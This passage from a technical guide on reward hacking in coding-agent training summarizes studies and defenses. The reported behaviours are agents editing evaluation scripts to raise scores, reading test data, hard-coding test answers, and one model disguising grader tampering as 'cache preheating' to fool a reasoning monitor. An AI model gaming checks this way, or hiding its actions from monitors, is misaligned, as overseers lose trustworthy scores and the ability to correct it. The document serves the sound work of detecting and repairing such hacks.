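*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such a comparison. An agent edits a machine-learning project to improve its test score, and the script that computes the score is in the agent's workspace. The benchmark compares the score from that script with one from an untouched external copy. It also records changes to the script's hash and logs which data files the training code reads.

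Two small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were the agents in credit-risk prediction, image classification and sentiment classification tasks. Scripted attacks tampered with the score and read the test data in every unprotected episode. Scoring with external code stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the data leak. With both defenses, none of the 120 attacks per model succeeded.

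Agents tampered with the evaluation in half of their episodes without being told to cheat. These attempts succeeded when the workspace script set the score, but never when the external code did. However, the benchmark counts any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt. The rate was exactly 0.5 for both models, and two agent setups each contributed half the episodes, so one setup may have edited the script every time and the other never.

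External scoring raised the median running time by 25–31% for these agents. It also removed the evidence of tampering, because the benchmark then replaces the reported score with the trusted one. A builder who wants to detect tampering as well as block it has to save both scores. Scoring code can still import an altered library even if the code itself is untouched, but Atinafu and Cohen leave the integrity of dependencies to future work.

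The two scores can differ even when the agent has changed nothing, as they did in 7 of 120 control episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. The benchmark classifies a difference as inconclusive unless a changed hash or a logged file access also points to tampering.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) graded submissions a second time in a different way, using test cases the agent had never seen. On problems with clear requirements, nine submissions from three coding agents passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers judged four of the nine to be honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The hidden tests also missed some bad work, including three submissions from Claude Code that used a heuristic instead of a general solution.

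Slow code is a common cause of false alarms in clean regrading, especially if the fresh container has a shorter time limit. Random inputs, different hardware and a missing package that the solution needs can also cause them.

Unreliable tests add a predictable amount of noise. If a test suite fails at random in 2% of runs, a correct submission gets two different results with probability

2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.039

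If random failures alone caused these disagreements, half should be a pass followed by a failure, and half the reverse. A clear excess of submissions that pass only in the used container therefore points to another cause. The builder can then compare those submissions' file-system changes to separate tampering from honest installations.

### An automated attack-and-repair loop

Fixed checks cover only the tricks that the builder has thought of. To look for others, Zeng and colleagues use one model to attack a grader and another copy of it to make repairs. Each round has these steps:

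1. The attacker reads the grader's source and the output list, then makes up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task.
2. A judge separates hacks from honest solutions, so that the repairer doesn't try to block correct work.
3. The repairer changes the grader, the agent's environment or the output list.
4. A reviewing model rejects any repair that hides the tests or weakens them without an adequate replacement.
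5. The pipeline replays stored honest solutions, and all of them must pass.
6. A model that has seen neither the grader nor a reference solution attempts the task, and its solution must pass.

If a repair fails one of the last three steps, the repairer receives the reasons and tries again. An accepted repair becomes the target of the next attack. In the Astropy task, for example, the attacker moved from NumPy's assertion helper to the helper that replaced it.

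The attacker needs to see the source because the attacker is weaker than the models the grader will face. When the team withheld the source from the attacker during repairs, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2% of attempts in the final test, where it could read the source. After the full process, it succeeded in 63.1%. The next table shows how the full process changed the results on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Round 0 is separation alone.

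| Rounds | Honest solves | Cheating, no hints | Cheating, eight known attacks | Cheating, grader's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

More than half of the improvement against attackers with the source came in the first two rounds. Their success rate was still falling at round 15, so more rounds would probably have lowered it further.

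Without the three validation steps, the final rate for these attackers was lower, at 57.5%, which made the grader look safer. But honest solves fell to 71.2%, compared with 91.2% for the full process. Most of that drop had happened by round two, and it was concentrated in particular tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 100 of the 102 tasks at least once with validation and only 75 without it. In training without validation, the policy would get no reward for correct work on the tasks that were solved only with it.

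Zhong and colleagues ran into this problem with an earlier version of the loop. To save time on KernelBench, they validated repairs only with the reference solution, which didn't use PyTorch's standard function for compiling custom GPU code. The repairs blocked that function, and the final grader rejected every attack and every honest solution. After the team relaxed two of the defenses, the grader accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and still blocked all the attacks.

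A fresh honest attempt doesn't catch every overly strict repair. The earlier loop included such an attempt on Terminal Bench, but the honest solve rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task about debugging logistic regression, a repair compared gradients with those of a reference program, so it rejected solutions that added regularization, a common way to limit overfitting.

The newer loop cost an average of $1.45 per task on the 105 Terminal Bench tasks the team ran. At that price, 10,000 environments would cost $14,500. The estimate leaves out calls to the judge and the patch reviewer, which the team didn't meter. KernelBench cost $4.42 per task. On Terminal Bench, the version that skipped validation cost more than the full loop, at $2.08 per task.

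A cheaper alternative is to collect up to 15 attacks on the separated grader and repair it once. This cost $0.24 per task, but with validation, Claude Opus 5 still had a success rate of 83.3% when given the source.

### Rates per trial and per task

The attack rates above are *per trial*, meaning the share of all attempts that succeeded. A *per-task* rate is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. Two graders with the same per-trial rate can need quite different repairs, as these results for attackers with the source show:

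| Attacker and benchmark | Per trial | Per task | Successes per hacked task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal Bench | 63.1% | 71.6% | 2.6 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, KernelBench | 62.9% | 90.6% | 2.1 of 3 |

On Terminal Bench, the successes were concentrated in 73 of the 102 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 beat most of those 73 on every attempt. If all tasks had been equally vulnerable, a 63.1% success rate would have produced at least one success on about 95% of them. The builder could therefore remove or repair the 73 tasks and keep the other 29. On KernelBench, GPT-5.6-Sol beat nearly every task at least once, so few tasks could be kept.

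The per-trial rate indicates how often training would reinforce a hack, while the per-task rate indicates how many environments contain one. Reporting only the per-trial rate can hide that most tasks remain hackable. The per-task rate rises with the number of attempts, so it means little unless the report states that number.

One confirmed success in three attempts proves that a task is hackable, but three failures are only weak evidence that it isn't. If an attack works 20% of the time, all three attempts fail with probability 0.8³ = 51%. Even a true success rate of 63% is compatible with three failures at the usual 95% confidence level. The same caution applies to the loop's "robust" status, which it assigns when the attacker fails three times under certain conditions. Zeng and colleagues say the status isn't a security guarantee.

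Training gives a policy many more chances. If it visits a task ten times with eight rollouts each, a trick that works in 2% of attempts has an 80% chance of turning up at least once:

1 − 0.98^80 ≈ 0.80

To show with 95% confidence that the success rate on one task is below 1%, the builder would need 299 attempts without a success. That is too many to run on each of thousands of tasks, so monitoring has to continue once training starts.

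### What to do with a tampered rollout

Once a check finds tampering, the builder can give the rollout zero reward, drop it from the training data, or keep its reward and repair the environment. In the earlier group of eight, with one honest pass, two tampered passes and five failures, zero reward gives each tampered pass an advantage of −0.125. Dropping the two tampered passes leaves six rollouts, so training neither encourages nor discourages the tampering. Keeping the reward gives each tampered pass an advantage of +0.625 in this update, but the same trick fails once the environment is repaired.

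*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared these responses in 20 training runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The main runs used 256 Python projects with eight kinds of deliberate weakness, including objects that can fake equality and a writable module that compares outputs. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of cheating, so it had already learned some ways to cheat.

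In the repair runs, a larger Qwen model patched an environment whenever a detector found a suspicious pass. The detector looked for changed test files, unauthorized reads and interference with comparisons, and replayed the code in a clean sandbox. A patch took effect only if it left the task's requirements intact, made the exploit fail and let known-good solutions pass. The program could then apply the same patch to similar projects.

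The hacking rate below is the average over the 160 training steps. Pass@8 is the share of 120 held-out tasks that the model solved correctly at least once in eight attempts.

| Response | Hacking during training | Held-out Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Zero reward, from a monitor that reads reasoning and code | 39.55% | 24.2% |
| Zero reward, from a monitor that reads code only | 0.25% | 39.2% |
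| Zero reward, from the execution-based detector | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Drop the whole task | 44.62% | 21.7% |
| Drop the rollout | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair that environment | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair it and similar ones | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The results from the monitor that read the model's reasoning are the strongest argument against penalties. The model could still tamper with the grader and earn the reward if it hid what it was doing. It learned to describe loading recorded test answers as "cache preheating", and after step 67 the monitor caught less than 1% of hacks. The share of passing rollouts whose code matched their stated reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%.

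Penalties also punish honest work when the detector is wrong. The code-only monitor flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. With the execution-based detector, slow but correct programs timed out in the clean sandbox, and the run penalized more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks. In two of the repair runs, the same detector raised 448 false alarms, but the validation steps rejected all the resulting patches, and no valid solution lost its reward.

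Even so, the execution-based penalty nearly eliminated hacking and produced a much better model than doing nothing. The penalty takes effect immediately and needs no repair model. Penalties from the Qwen Team's monitor, described earlier, also made rewarded shortcuts rare. An agent can't get past a manifest comparison by rewording its reasoning, which is also true of the execution-based detector.

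The advantage of repair over penalties is also less certain than it appears in the table. Lu and colleagues ran each condition once with the same random seed, so their statistical tests account for the choice of held-out tasks but not for variation between training runs. When they delayed each repair by 50 steps, hacking stayed at 0.38% but Pass@8 was only 39.2%, close to the result with penalties. The propagated repairs also benefited because the team had built projects in families of 32 that shared the same weakness.

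Dropping whole tasks worked badly because a single alarm among 16 rollouts permanently removed a task. By step 55, the run had lost 251 of its 256 tasks. Dropping individual rollouts worked much better, but it left 18.2% of groups with no difference in reward to learn from, mostly on hard tasks.

For package tampering, grading in a fresh container makes part of this choice unnecessary. If the reward depends only on the result in that container, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever the agent did to its packages, and a correct answer keeps its reward even if the agent left a stray edit behind. The builder can then use the alarms to find environments that need repair, and penalise only the tricks that still work in the fresh container.

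Sometimes the task is at fault. In *EVILGENIE*, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded the answers to 4 of 9 problems whose tests were ambiguous or wrong, but to only 1 of 145 ordinary problems. One of the ambiguous problems had a huge number of correct answers, but its tests accepted only one. Penalizing the agent on that problem would leave it with no honest way to earn the reward.

Repairs work best early in training. Lu and colleagues also repaired environments after a model had learned to cheat. Hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but on held-out tasks with unrepaired graders, 85.7% of the model's attempts were still hacks. A builder who discovers that tampering has earned rewards for many steps should therefore consider going back to a checkpoint from before the tampering began. The builder can find that point using saved file-system diffs and rewards from each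 rollout.
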